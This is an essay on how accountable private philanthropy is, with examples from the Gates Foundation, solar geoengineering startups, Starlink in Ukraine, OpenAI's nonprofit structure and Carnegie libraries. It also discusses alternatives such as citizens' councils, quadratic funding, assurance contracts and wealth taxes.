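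The Gates Foundation gave $81 million in grants for advocacy and policy work in Germany between 2007 and 2024, according to *The Gates Foundation's network diplomacy in European donor countries* (De Bengy Puyvallée, Storeng and Rushton, 2025). Yet the government planned further cuts to global health funding in its draft budget for 2027, over the objections of leading health policymakers (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding*). So the foundation can influence the German government without controlling it. Parliament can also reject the cuts, but no German body votes on the foundation's budget.

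### Is admitting failure a form of accountability?

Defenders of private giving can reply that donors correct themselves faster than governments do. In 2017, before the final evaluation came out, Gates told a meeting of big-city school leaders that his foundation would stop funding new projects based on rating teachers, a decision that needed nobody else's permission. Some of the staff, contractors and politicians who would lose from closing a public programme can often block the closure. D.A.R.E., for example, sends police officers into American schools to warn children about drugs. By 1994 a review of its evaluations had found that it did little to reduce drug use, yet about three-quarters of school districts were still using it in the early 2000s.

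The seven Gates sites also kept many of the policies after the programme had failed to help pupils, partly because they liked them and partly because state law now required them. Even after a donor abandons an idea, any laws it helped to inspire stay in force until legislators repeal them.

This is a real advantage of private money, but the teacher programme is a weaker example of it than it looks. The programme ran for about seven years, and Gates announced the change after the main spending was over. He decided not to repeat a mistake, which is valuable but easier than stopping one while it is under way.

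His honesty was also voluntary. If he had read the same results and carried on, school districts could have turned down his next grant, but nobody could have made him stop or repay what the last one cost them. A donor who never commissions an evaluation faces even less pressure, because there are no bad results to publish. We also hear most about donors who admit their failures, so we can't infer much from them about the rest.

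Embarrassment can act partly as a sanction. According to GW Today's *Why Did $100 Million New Jersey School Reform Fail?*, Russakoff thinks Zuckerberg drew lessons from Newark, including never to bypass the communities he gives to. This is partly accountability and partly good character. The press found the facts and readers judged them, but the embarrassment affected Zuckerberg only because he cared what people thought.

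The Gates Foundation also backed inBloom, a scheme to store American pupils' records in one database. Parents objected that it threatened their children's privacy, New York's legislature barred the state from sharing data with it, and it closed in 2014. Parents and legislators could stop inBloom because it was useless without the records that schools held. The public has much less power to stop someone who pays for a private laboratory, because that work depends much less on public cooperation.

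## What changes when one person's project is a technology that affects everyone?

If a billionaire's laboratory fails to slow ageing, the billionaire loses some money and hardly anyone else is worse off. Other private projects can harm people who never agreed to them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, partly to hunt them. He reportedly thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied rapidly and destroyed large areas of farmland.

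Austin needed nobody's agreement, which defenders of private wealth count as a strength. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses his rabbits to show how acting without agreement can be dangerous. Many other people could have brought rabbits to Australia and hadn't, but it took only one person who misjudged the risk.

### The unilateralist's curse

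Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and each of 20 rich people could start it alone. All 20 want only what is best for everyone. Each studies the project separately and has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is a good idea.

1. Each person has a 95% chance of judging correctly and leaving the project alone.
2. The chance that all 20 leave it alone is 0.95^20, or about 36%.
3. Otherwise at least one person goes ahead, so the harmful project happens about 64% of the time.

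If *N* people can each launch a bad project alone, and each independently has a probability *p* of misjudging it as good, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The same formula gives the chance that at least one of the 20 committees wrongly blocks a good project.

| Chance that each person misjudges | 1 person | 20 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | over 99% |
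| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

The problem is that the most optimistic person decides, even though nobody in this example is greedy or reckless and the group's average estimate may be exactly right. Something similar happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

People are less likely to mistake a harmful project for a good one when the harm is greater. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each person's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the harm is about as large as a typical error, 16% of people will mistake the project for a good one, and if four people can each start it, there is an even chance that one of them will. If the harm is three times as large, only about 0.1% will make that mistake. So the curse is weaker for obvious disasters, unless a great many people can cause one. If all 3,428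 of the world's billionaires could afford the project, even a 0.1% error rate would give a 97% chance that somebody started it.

As with the committees, the result changes if people make the same mistakes. If all 20 relied on the same faulty report, the chance would stay near 5%. Real funders are probably somewhere between full independence and identical errors, since many of them know one another and hire the same experts.

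### How much should a funder hold back?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should do so less often than their own judgement suggests. They say funders can follow it by sharing their evidence before deciding. If that isn't possible, a funder can ask why nobody else has gone ahead, and act only if the project looks good by a wide margin. Funders can also leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote, even if they still think the result is wrong. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they settled on safety rules at a conference the next year.

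Voting greatly reduces the risk of harmful projects in this model. If five people each have a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful project, it goes ahead 23% of the time when any of them can start it, but only about 0.1% of the time when three of the five have to agree. Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. A vote among Australian landowners who wanted something to hunt might have prevented a careless mistake, but it would have left out the farmers who lost their crops. A vote among billionaires would also leave out other people affected by their projects.

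This caution also blocks good projects. Katharine McCormick's fellow heirs, for example, might well have voted against paying for research on the contraceptive pill. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed. They suggest that people remember the rebels who turned out to be right, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of it.

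*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that those pressures still exist, since people who break with the majority still risk their jobs, friends and funding. It argues that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to a specific harm instead of a general rule. This is convincing for projects whose failure would do little harm, but much less so when nobody can undo the damage, because the harm may become clear only once it is too late, as it did with the rabbits.

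Another objection is that sensible people would allow for the curse without any rule. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, also on LessWrong, works through their reasoning. My decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably think the project is bad and I should hold back. But if everybody reasons this way, I learn nothing from the others' inaction and should trust my own judgement again. People who like the project can escape this circle by acting only some of the time.

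In the post's model, suppose any of 15 people can launch a project alone, and each person's impression of it is right 75% of the time. Each person with a favourable impression should then act about 15% of the time. A harmful project goes ahead about 43% of the time under this rule, compared with 99% if everyone acts on their own impression, but the group also misses a good project about 18% of the time. Individual restraint therefore helps a lot, but a majority vote does far better, getting either kind of project wrong less than 2% of the time.

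Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks that existing institutions usually deal with the curse. A chemist can propose a doubtful drug candidate because it must go through years of trials before it reaches patients. Armstrong worries about the curse mainly where such checks are missing, as with new technologies, weakly regulated industries and small risks of an enormous disaster. By that standard, most philanthropy needs little extra caution, but some privately funded technology needs a lot.

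### When whoever wants the most decides

The curse comes from mistakes about what is good for everyone, but a related problem arises when people want different things. *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2015) explains this problem using solar geoengineering, the cooling of the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The best-known method would spread tiny particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Volcanoes do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two.

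Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries free ride and do too little. Weitzman roughly estimates that reflecting enough sunlight to offset this century's expected warming would cost $8 billion a year, which many countries could afford alone. If every country can cheaply add reflective particles and none can easily remove them, the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everybody. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem.

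Suppose five countries with equal populations want to cool the planet by 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1 degree. Suppose also, following Weitzman, that too much cooling is worse than too little, so a country loses three points for each quarter-degree beyond what it wanted and one point for each quarter-degree short of it.

| Cooling | How the countries reach it | Points lost by all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody acts | 10 |
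| ¼ degree | Any increase needs three-quarters of the votes | 9 |
| ½ degree | Any increase needs half of the votes | 12 |
| 1 degree | The keenest country acts alone | 30 |

If any one of five countries can cool the planet alone, the country that wants the most cooling gets its way, and the group does three times as badly as if nobody had acted. Weitzman proves that when too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, requiring a three-quarters majority for each increase always gives the best total outcome. Four of the five countries would vote for a quarter of a degree of cooling, but only three would vote to increase it to half a degree, which is short of three-quarters, so the cooling stops at a quarter of a degree.

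The proof assumes that every country weighs too much cooling against too little in the same way, and Weitzman calls his own proposal for a world assembly naive. No such assembly exists, and a country determined to have more cooling would have little reason to obey it. However, *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), a paper on climate and financial markets, points out that fear of one country acting alone may push the others to agree on a joint plan first.

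Weitzman's free drivers are countries, but a few individuals could also afford $8 billion a year. At that price, Elon Musk's fortune could pay for about a century of cooling. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, estimate that a large programme would cost more, tens of billions of dollars a year. They agree that the wealthiest people might be able to pay for one, but conclude that no individual could carry it out.

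One study considered a programme that would cool the planet by one degree by 2050. It would need roughly a hundred to several hundred aircraft that can carry heavy loads at high altitude, and no such aircraft exist. Only a few companies could build them, and they depend so heavily on their governments that they would be unlikely to do so against a government's wishes. The programme would also need airbases near the equator, both north and south of it. About ten countries could manage this, but only the United States and China could do it if other powerful countries objected.

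If each of the ten had an independent 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%, compared with about 10% for two countries. Even those two would have reasons not to act alone. SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment*, an explainer by Horton, lists sanctions and even military strikes among the possible responses, while the benefits would take years to arrive and would go to the whole world.

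The argument is strongest for fast, large-scale cooling, which Horton and colleagues themselves don't consider sensible. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner (2019) consider a very different method, in which many private groups or individuals each launch small balloons. They conclude that this seems technically possible and affordable, and that governments might find it very hard to control. But thousands of people would have to agree to take part, so the concern would be a rich person who paid them all.

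### Private money and solar geoengineering

Stardust Solutions, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023, is the best-funded private company in the field. It has raised $75 million, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). That includes $60 million from October 2025, which *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) called the largest fundraising round for any company of its kind. Lowercarbon Capital, the investor Chris Sacca's firm, led that round, and the Agnelli family's investment company, a major shareholder in Ferrari, also took part.

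Stardust wants to sell governments its particles for cooling the planet, along with the means to spread and monitor them, rather than do the cooling by itself, and its chief executive has pledged not to use the technology without governments' approval, as Just Security reported. If he keeps his word, the main risk is that the company will influence the governments that have to decide. It has hired a Washington lobbying firm and earns nothing from this business unless some government agrees. It is also seeking patents on its particles, so a country that came to depend on them might have only one supplier.

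Stardust has also written safety rules for the field. Hiar (2026), in *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*, reports that it did so because governments have written so few. The rules may be good, but a company that writes its own standards can also change them. Its record on openness is mixed. In 2025 Politico reported that a 2023 investor presentation described outdoor tests Stardust had carried out without the public's knowledge. Stardust told SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a public list of such tests, that these were only equipment checks using materials like the white smoke from air shows. The company had planned to test its particles inside an aircraft in April 2026, but later reports said it had no current plans for outdoor tests.

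Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, has behaved more like Austin. It sells "cooling credits" to pay for launching balloons that carry sulphur dioxide. "We shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it," its founder, Luke Iseman, told Noema in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The company launches far too few balloons to affect the climate. In December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

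Governments have mostly responded piecemeal. Iseman launched his first balloons from Mexico without asking permission, and in January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban such experiments. The US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information from Make Sunsets in April 2025. Tennessee and Florida have passed laws against releasing substances to change the weather or the sunlight. But a ban in one place doesn't protect its residents from particles released elsewhere, and governments have not agreed on anything wider. Countries have brought two resolutions on the subject to the United Nations Environment Assembly and adopted neither (Lazard 2026, in *Planetary Power*, a collection of essays from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank).

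Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is instead spending £56.8 million of public money to find out whether any method could be feasible, safe and governable. The money pays for 26 projects from 2026 to 2029, including work on ethics and a few small outdoor experiments, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*. At recent exchange rates, the budget is about what Stardust has raised. The agency names its projects and has no product to sell, so it is more open and independent than Stardust, but it isn't yet clear which will produce better science.

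Public pressure can also work against the more open researchers. Harvard gave up a small experiment in the stratosphere in 2024 after years of argument over who should have consented to it. Bill Gates was among the donors to the university's solar geoengineering research. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* observes that publicly visible experiments have met strong opposition, while similar work continues in less visible settings. Common rules on disclosure, which any large government could impose on its own companies and universities, would remove part of the advantage that secretive projects have over open ones.

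Philanthropy now helps organise the geoengineering field. In October 2026 an initiative run by Renaissance Philanthropy, a two-year-old nonprofit, brought more than 250 people to Reykjavik for a three-day summit. They remained deeply divided over money, rules and whether to use the technology at all (Heatmap, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). Cynthia Scharf of the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, told DW she worries about "private money coming in that's not accountable to anyone", because it could far exceed what governments have spent.

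A cooling programme also needs money for as long as it runs. The particles fall out of the air within a year or two, and they do not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. If someone cooled the planet for decades and then stopped, temperatures could rise very quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Private funding may not last for decades. A government can also end a programme, but it can tax the next generation to keep one running.

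### Starlink over Ukraine

Elon Musk has already had to decide who could use SpaceX's Starlink internet service in a war. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and attacked its communications. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked Musk for help on Twitter. Within hours Musk replied that the service was on, and the first terminals arrived soon after. No public agency had a comparable service or could have acted so quickly.

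Starlink soon became essential to Ukraine's army, and Musk's decisions began to affect the fighting. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted to attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with sea drones that relied on Starlink. Coverage was off near the coast, and Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. He said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. According to his biographer, Walter Isaacson, Musk had spoken to Russia's ambassador and feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography that Musk had ordered his engineers to switch coverage off, but later corrected this to say it had never been on.

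Another reported decision is more disputed. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had told SpaceX to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. According to the report, at least a hundred terminals went offline, soldiers lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson that November, so the lasting effect is hard to judge.

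Musk's fear of nuclear war was not foolish, since American officials also took the danger seriously that autumn. But they had intelligence on Russian forces, allies to consult and voters to answer to, while Musk had the ambassador's warning and his own judgement. Bostrom and colleagues treat a person who can block a plan alone as the reverse case of one who can start it alone. Musk could block Ukraine's plans alone because Ukraine relied on him as the single supplier of an essential service.

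The American government could have made the decision itself. Musk later said that US sanctions kept SpaceX from turning on service in Crimea without official approval, and that he would have done so if the president had ordered it. If that is right, the choice fell to him partly because the officials who could have overruled him never did. They also had financial leverage. CNN reported in October 2022 that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the cost, which the company put at nearly $400 million for the next year. It also reported that governments and other outside funders had paid at least part of the cost of about 85% of the terminals. Musk soon dropped the request, but these funders still had no contract specifying where the terminals would work.

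In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, and Poland pays for many of the country's subscriptions. SpaceX has also built a separate military network called Starshield. Musk said that the American government would own and control it, and that this was the proper arrangement. In December 2024 the European Union signed a €10.6 billion contract for its own network of about 290 satellites, compared with Starlink's thousands. It does not expect the network to be fully working until around 2030.

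Government control has not made Ukraine's access secure. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine to sign a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. The next month the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and Ukrainian users lost access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. People had accused Musk of secretly doing much the same thing, but here an elected government did it openly to gain leverage.

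Ukraine's most useful safeguard would probably be a second supplier, whoever owned it. SpaceX has been more cooperative than its critics might expect. Early in 2026, after Russian forces had begun putting smuggled Starlink terminals on their drones, the company worked with Fedorov, by then the defence minister, to block terminals that Ukraine had not registered. In this case, a private owner's power to cut off either army helped Ukraine, the country Musk's critics wanted him to help.

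### OpenAI and the limits of a gift

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, without needing to make money for investors. Musk, Peter Thiel and several others pledged a total of $1 billion. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly 13% of the pledge.

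By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most advanced AI would need computers costing billions of dollars a year, more than the full billion pledged to OpenAI could cover. Musk agreed, writing to them in December 2018, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He had left the board that February, after the other founders refused to give him control of a proposed for-profit company or merge OpenAI with his car company, Tesla.

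In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, more than seven times what all the donors had given, and billions more later. Some of the original donors were rich enough to give much more than they did. They faced the free-riding problem and also the question of who would control the result, which Friedman's example leaves out.

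OpenAI's structure gave its nonprofit board the legal power to dismiss the company's chief executive, and in November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The board's duty was to humanity, but it had little practical control over a company whose staff and main investor were ready to go elsewhere.

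In late 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had the power to object, because charities may not give away their assets for private gain. After talks with both offices, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

The final arrangement, in October 2025, gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company. That stake was worth about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times what the donors had given. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop the release of a new model. On safety and security questions, the directors have to put the mission ahead of the shareholders' profits.

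Critics still thought the public had lost out, because the nonprofit had once controlled everything and investors' profits had been capped. The attorneys general also negotiated the terms in private, but both are elected, and they won conditions that neither the donors nor the public could have won alone. Given what happened in 2023, it is uncertain whether the Foundation's directors would use their powers against a very profitable company.

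Musk sued in 2024 to stop the change, arguing that OpenAI had betrayed the charitable purpose of his donations. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, but the board turned it down. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and in May the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding, which left open whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk was also an awkward defender of that promise because he now owned a competing AI company.

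Governments could have funded a public laboratory instead. They have paid billions for particle accelerators and space telescopes, and one of them could have paid for OpenAI's computers in 2017, but none did so on anything like the scale that Microsoft did. Officials got a say in OpenAI's future mainly because its founders had chosen to set up a charity. They would have had no such power over a rival that had been an ordinary company from the start. A law can apply to AI companies regardless of how they were founded. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest ones to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

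## Can private money move fast and still answer to the public?

Some donors have handed decisions to the public. Andrew Carnegie left town councils to run the libraries he had paid for, and others have let citizens choose where the money went.

### Carnegie built the libraries and towns ran them

Copp's *Carnegie Libraries* describes how a town got a library from Carnegie. The town wrote to his secretary, James Bertram, who sent back a form asking about its population, its existing library and the taxes it could raise. If Carnegie approved, the council had to supply a site and promise a yearly tax worth 10% of the gift. A $10,000 building cost the town $1,000 a year, so after ten years the town had spent as much as Carnegie.

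Carnegie and his foundation gave about $56 million for 2,509 libraries worldwide, 1,681 of them in the United States, according to the Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *Libraries*. Montilla (2026) reports that 1,353 of the American libraries, or about 80%, are still operating. Roughly 750 still use their original buildings, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Hundreds of Carnegie Libraries to Receive $10,000 Gifts* (2025). Some towns would have built a library anyway, since free public libraries were already spreading when Carnegie began.

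In *Knowledge Access*, the economists Enrico Berkes and Peter Nencka compared towns that built a Carnegie library with towns that applied and qualified for a grant but never built the library. Patenting rose by 7% to 11% in the library towns over the next 20 years. The towns that dropped out may have been worse run or less ambitious, in which case the true effect was smaller.

According to Carnegie Libraries Iowa's *Declined Carnegie Grants*, 225 US communities turned down a Carnegie library grant. In West Virginia, most refusals came from towns that couldn't find a site or raise 10% of the grant each year, according to e-WV, the state's online encyclopedia. Wheeling refused on principle. Steelworkers had died in the 1892 strike at Carnegie's Homestead mill, and the labour leaders who defeated the library levy called Wheeling a place "where Andrew Carnegie can't get a monument with his money."

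When taxpayers in Connellsville, Pennsylvania, wrote to Carnegie in 1900 to protest their new library tax, his office rejected the complaint because their elected council had approved the tax. Newark's parents had no such council when Mark Zuckerberg's money arrived. But Carnegie had little power to enforce a town's promise once the library was built. The town of Rutherford College, North Carolina, never kept its pledge, and by 1926 its library rarely opened, according to LHRT News' *The Women of Rutherford College North Carolina* (2026). In 1916 the economist Alvin Johnson visited 100 of the libraries and concluded that they needed trained staff more than new buildings. The construction grants ended soon afterward.

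The complaint that donors decide for other people applies much less to Carnegie's method, because nothing happened until an elected body voted for it and agreed to pay. He still chose what to offer, so a town that needed a sewer could get only a library, and from 1908 Bertram insisted on approving the plans. Giving control to a town also meant giving it to the town's majority, and many Southern libraries shut out Black residents. Carnegie paid for a small number of separate libraries for them, such as the branch that opened in Louisville in 1908.

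### An heiress lets fifty strangers decide

Marlene Engelhorn, a descendant of the founder of the chemical company BASF, inherited a fortune when her grandmother died in 2022. Austria had abolished its inheritance tax in 2008. Engelhorn thought the state should have taxed her, so she asked a randomly chosen group of residents to give away €25 million, about 90% of her inheritance.

In January 2024 Engelhorn's team sent invitations to 10,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 or over. The organisers picked 50 of those who replied, roughly matching the population in age, region, income and other characteristics. The council met in Salzburg over six weekends and heard from experts, and each member received €1,200 per weekend. Engelhorn gave up any veto. In June the council announced that it would divide the money among 77 organisations, in sums from about €40,000 to €1.6 million. The largest grant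 went to a nature conservation society.

Each council member was responsible for €500,000 on average, a good reason to pay attention, whereas an Austrian voter has almost no reason to study the national budget. Paying the members cost about €360,000, or 1.4% of the fund. The process was also quick, taking about five months from the first invitations to the grants.

The council was less representative than it looked, because only people who answered the letter could join, and they were probably keener on redistribution than those who ignored it. Critics on the right complained that the council favoured left-wing groups, such as the Momentum Institute, a think tank that supports wealth taxes. Nobody can vote the fifty members out if a grant goes badly, and they have gone back to their ordinary lives. They owed their power entirely to Engelhorn, who decided how much to give and could have kept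 all the money. The €25 million was also less than Austrian governments spend in an hour.

### Many small gifts steer one large pool

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a way to involve far more people in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019). People give small sums to projects they like, and a matching fund tops up each project. If the gifts to a project are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

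*F* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

Quadratic funding gives a project the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. With 100 gifts of $1, the square roots add up to 100, so the project gets $10,000. A single gift of $100 has a square root of 10, so the project gets $100 and the matching fund adds nothing.

| Gifts adding up to $100 | Project receives | Paid by the matching fund |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
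| 25 people give $4 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| 4 people give $25 | $400 | $300 |
| 1 person gives $100 | $100 | $0 |

The formula removes the reason to free ride. Suppose each of the 100 people gets a hundredth of a project's benefit, so another dollar spent on it is worth one cent to each. Normally none of them would give. Under quadratic funding, when someone who has given $1 adds another cent, the project gets almost exactly one more dollar, which is worth the cent it cost them.

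In general, let *S* be the sum of the square roots of everyone's contributions. An extra dollar from somebody who has given *c* adds *S*/√*c* dollars to the project. People stop giving when that addition is worth only a dollar to them, which happens when their own benefit from the project's last dollar is √*c*/*S*. These fractions add up to 1 across everyone, so the last dollar produces a dollar of benefit in total, which is the point where spending ought to stop.

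This works only if somebody fills the matching fund, which pays 99% of the cost in the first row of the table. If the fund can cover only a tenth of the match, a $1 giver's next dollar adds about $11 instead of $100, and most of the temptation to free ride returns. Quadratic funding is therefore mainly a way to spend a rich donor's money according to what many people want.

Large givers also keep some extra influence. If 100 people have given $1 each, another $1 gift adds $201 to the project, while a $100 gift adds $2,100. A gift 100 times as large has about ten times the effect, so influence is more equal than in ordinary giving but less equal than in a vote.

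The greatest weakness of quadratic funding is cheating. A person with $100 can open 100 fake accounts, give $1 from each to their own project, and collect $10,000. Real people can collude too. A project could pay 100 people $5 each to give it $1, spending $500 to collect $10,000. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding site that has run quadratic funding rounds for open-source software since 2019, has had to work hard to check that its donors are separate people.

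Buterin also suggested changing the formula, which adds up a match for every pair of donors. Two people who give $1 each bring in $2, and 100 people make 4,950 pairs. Under his change, the fund can pay less for pairs who often support the same projects. That makes fake accounts less profitable, but it also penalises a real village whose residents all support the same school and clinic.

### Paying only if others pay

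An assurance contract does not require a rich donor. Each person pledges to pay for a project only if enough others pledge too. Friedman's unanimous contract among five billionaires is an example, and so is a campaign on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, which takes backers' money only if the project reaches its target.

Each of the hundred households behind the river bank would save $200 if they all spent $100. An organiser offers a contract under which the bank goes up only if all hundred sign. A household that refuses now loses the whole $200, so it can't free ride. But a household that expects others to refuse may still not bother to sign, because signing would gain it nothing.

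In *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998), the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser promise a small bonus, say $5, to everyone who signed if the contract fails.

| What the other 99 households do | Gain from signing | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | $100 | $0 |
| At least one refuses | $5 | $0 |

Signing is now better whatever the others do, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. If everyone sees this, they all sign, the bank is built, and the organiser never pays a bonus. The organiser can profit by charging each household $110, which still leaves the household $90 better off.

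The scheme is harder to run in a real village. If one household expects to save only $80, it will refuse, and the organiser will owe the other 99 a total of $495. The organiser could require only 80 signatures at $125 each, but then a household that expects 80 others to sign does better by staying out and saving $200 without contributing. Households must also believe that the bank won't be built if too few sign. If 99 have signed, everyone would gain from building most of the bank anyway, and a household that refuses may count on that.

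Experiments suggest that the bonus helps. Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding* (2021) that laboratory campaigns succeeded more often when early backers would get a bonus if the campaign failed. Field tests with bonuses have been few and small.

Plain assurance contracts have a longer record. In 2007 researchers asked residents of Jamestown, Rhode Island, to pay farmers to delay cutting hay so that bobolinks, a grassland bird, could raise their young. Residents would get their money back if the pledges fell short. The project raised enough to protect some fields, and conservation groups later used the idea elsewhere in New England. On Kickstarter about two in five campaigns reach their target, but most backers are paying for a game or gadget they will receive themselves, so its success rate is weak evidence about funding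 public goods.

These contracts avoid most of the objections to big donors, since nobody pays without agreeing and no one person decides. They do less for people with nothing to pledge, because an organiser has no reason to consider their needs. A rich donor could help cheaply by guaranteeing the bonuses. In the village, $495 would be enough to guarantee them for a $10,000 project.

### Changing the rules for foundations and tax breaks

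Legislators can also change the rules for donors, for example by raising the share of assets that American foundations must pay out each year, currently 5%. Suppose a foundation starts with $1 billion and its investments earn 5% a year after inflation. At a 5% payout, it gives away about $980 million over 20 years and still has $950 million. At 10%, it gives away about $1.23 billion and has $320 million left. The higher payout gets more money to the public sooner but leaves less for people living later.

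Limiting how long foundations can last would go further. In 1969 the Senate Finance Committee proposed ending foundations' tax exemption after 40 years, but the full Senate removed that provision. A 40-year limit would leave plenty of time for the long experiments that Rob Reich values, and would stop donors from directing money for generations after their deaths. Neither rule would give the public any say over how a living donor spends.

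Tax credits address a different complaint, that the deduction gives rich donors more help per dollar. A flat credit of, say, 25% would subsidize every donated dollar at the same rate, though someone who gave a thousand times as much would still get a thousand times the help. Vouchers would give everyone the same amount to donate. The deduction costs roughly $60 billion a year, enough to give each American adult a voucher of a little over $200 for a charity of their choice.

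Since 2017, Seattle has tried something similar for elections, giving residents four $25 vouchers to pass on to local candidates. In each of the first few elections, fewer than one in ten residents used them. A charity voucher might do better, or people might give it to whichever charity advertised most. Vouchers would fund only what many people already know about, so they wouldn't replace a funder who backs an obscure vaccine.

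Congress has recently made the charitable deduction slightly less generous to the rich. Donors who itemize can no longer deduct gifts below 0.5% of their income, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, so someone with an income of $10 million gets no tax break on the first $50,000. *How new charitable deduction rules will cut giving* (Uchida, 2026) reports an estimate that the new rules together will reduce donations by $5.69 billion a year, about 1% of what Americans give. Earlier drafts of the law would have taxed large foundations more heavily, as Chief Investment Officer's *How Tax Policy Changes Are Altering Charitable Giving* notes, but Congress dropped that part.

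### California votes on a tax on billionaires

Patriotic Millionaires' *Philanthropy can't save the world. Taxes can* argues that Bill Gates would do more good by working to stop anyone from becoming as rich as he is. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, which would have been a step in that direction. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of anyone who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 and had more than $1 billion. Ninety per cent of the money would have gone to health care, and most of the rest to education and food assistance.

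Supporters hoped the tax would raise about $100 billion, 5% of the roughly $2 trillion that California's 200 or so billionaires own. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, in *Proposition 40* (2026), expected it to raise tens of billions, with a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax if billionaires left. At that rate, if the tax raised $30 billion, the losses would take at least 30 years to exceed that amount. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* estimates a net loss of $25 billion in the long run. The two estimates differ mainly in how much income tax the state would lose if billionaires left.

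Opponents also said the tax would hurt charities. Philanthropy Roundtable's *How a California Wealth Tax Proposal Could Undermine Philanthropy* relied on Ring and Thoresen's *Wealth Taxation and Charitable Giving* (2023), which found that a 1% wealth tax in Norway reduced giving by 26%. But the Norwegian tax began at about $250,000 of household assets, according to Texas McCombs' *Higher Wealth Taxes Equal Less Philanthropy*, so most people who paid it were far from being billionaires. An annual tax like Norway's also lowers the return on saving, which a one-time tax on existing wealth doesn't do unless people expect another.

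Even a 26% fall in giving would have been small next to the tax revenue. If California's billionaires give away 0.5% of their wealth each year, as the 400 richest Americans recently did, they give $10 billion, and charities would lose $2.6 billion a year. A tax that raised $50 billion would cover about 19 years of such losses, though a dollar of tax revenue may not do as much good as a dollar given to charity.

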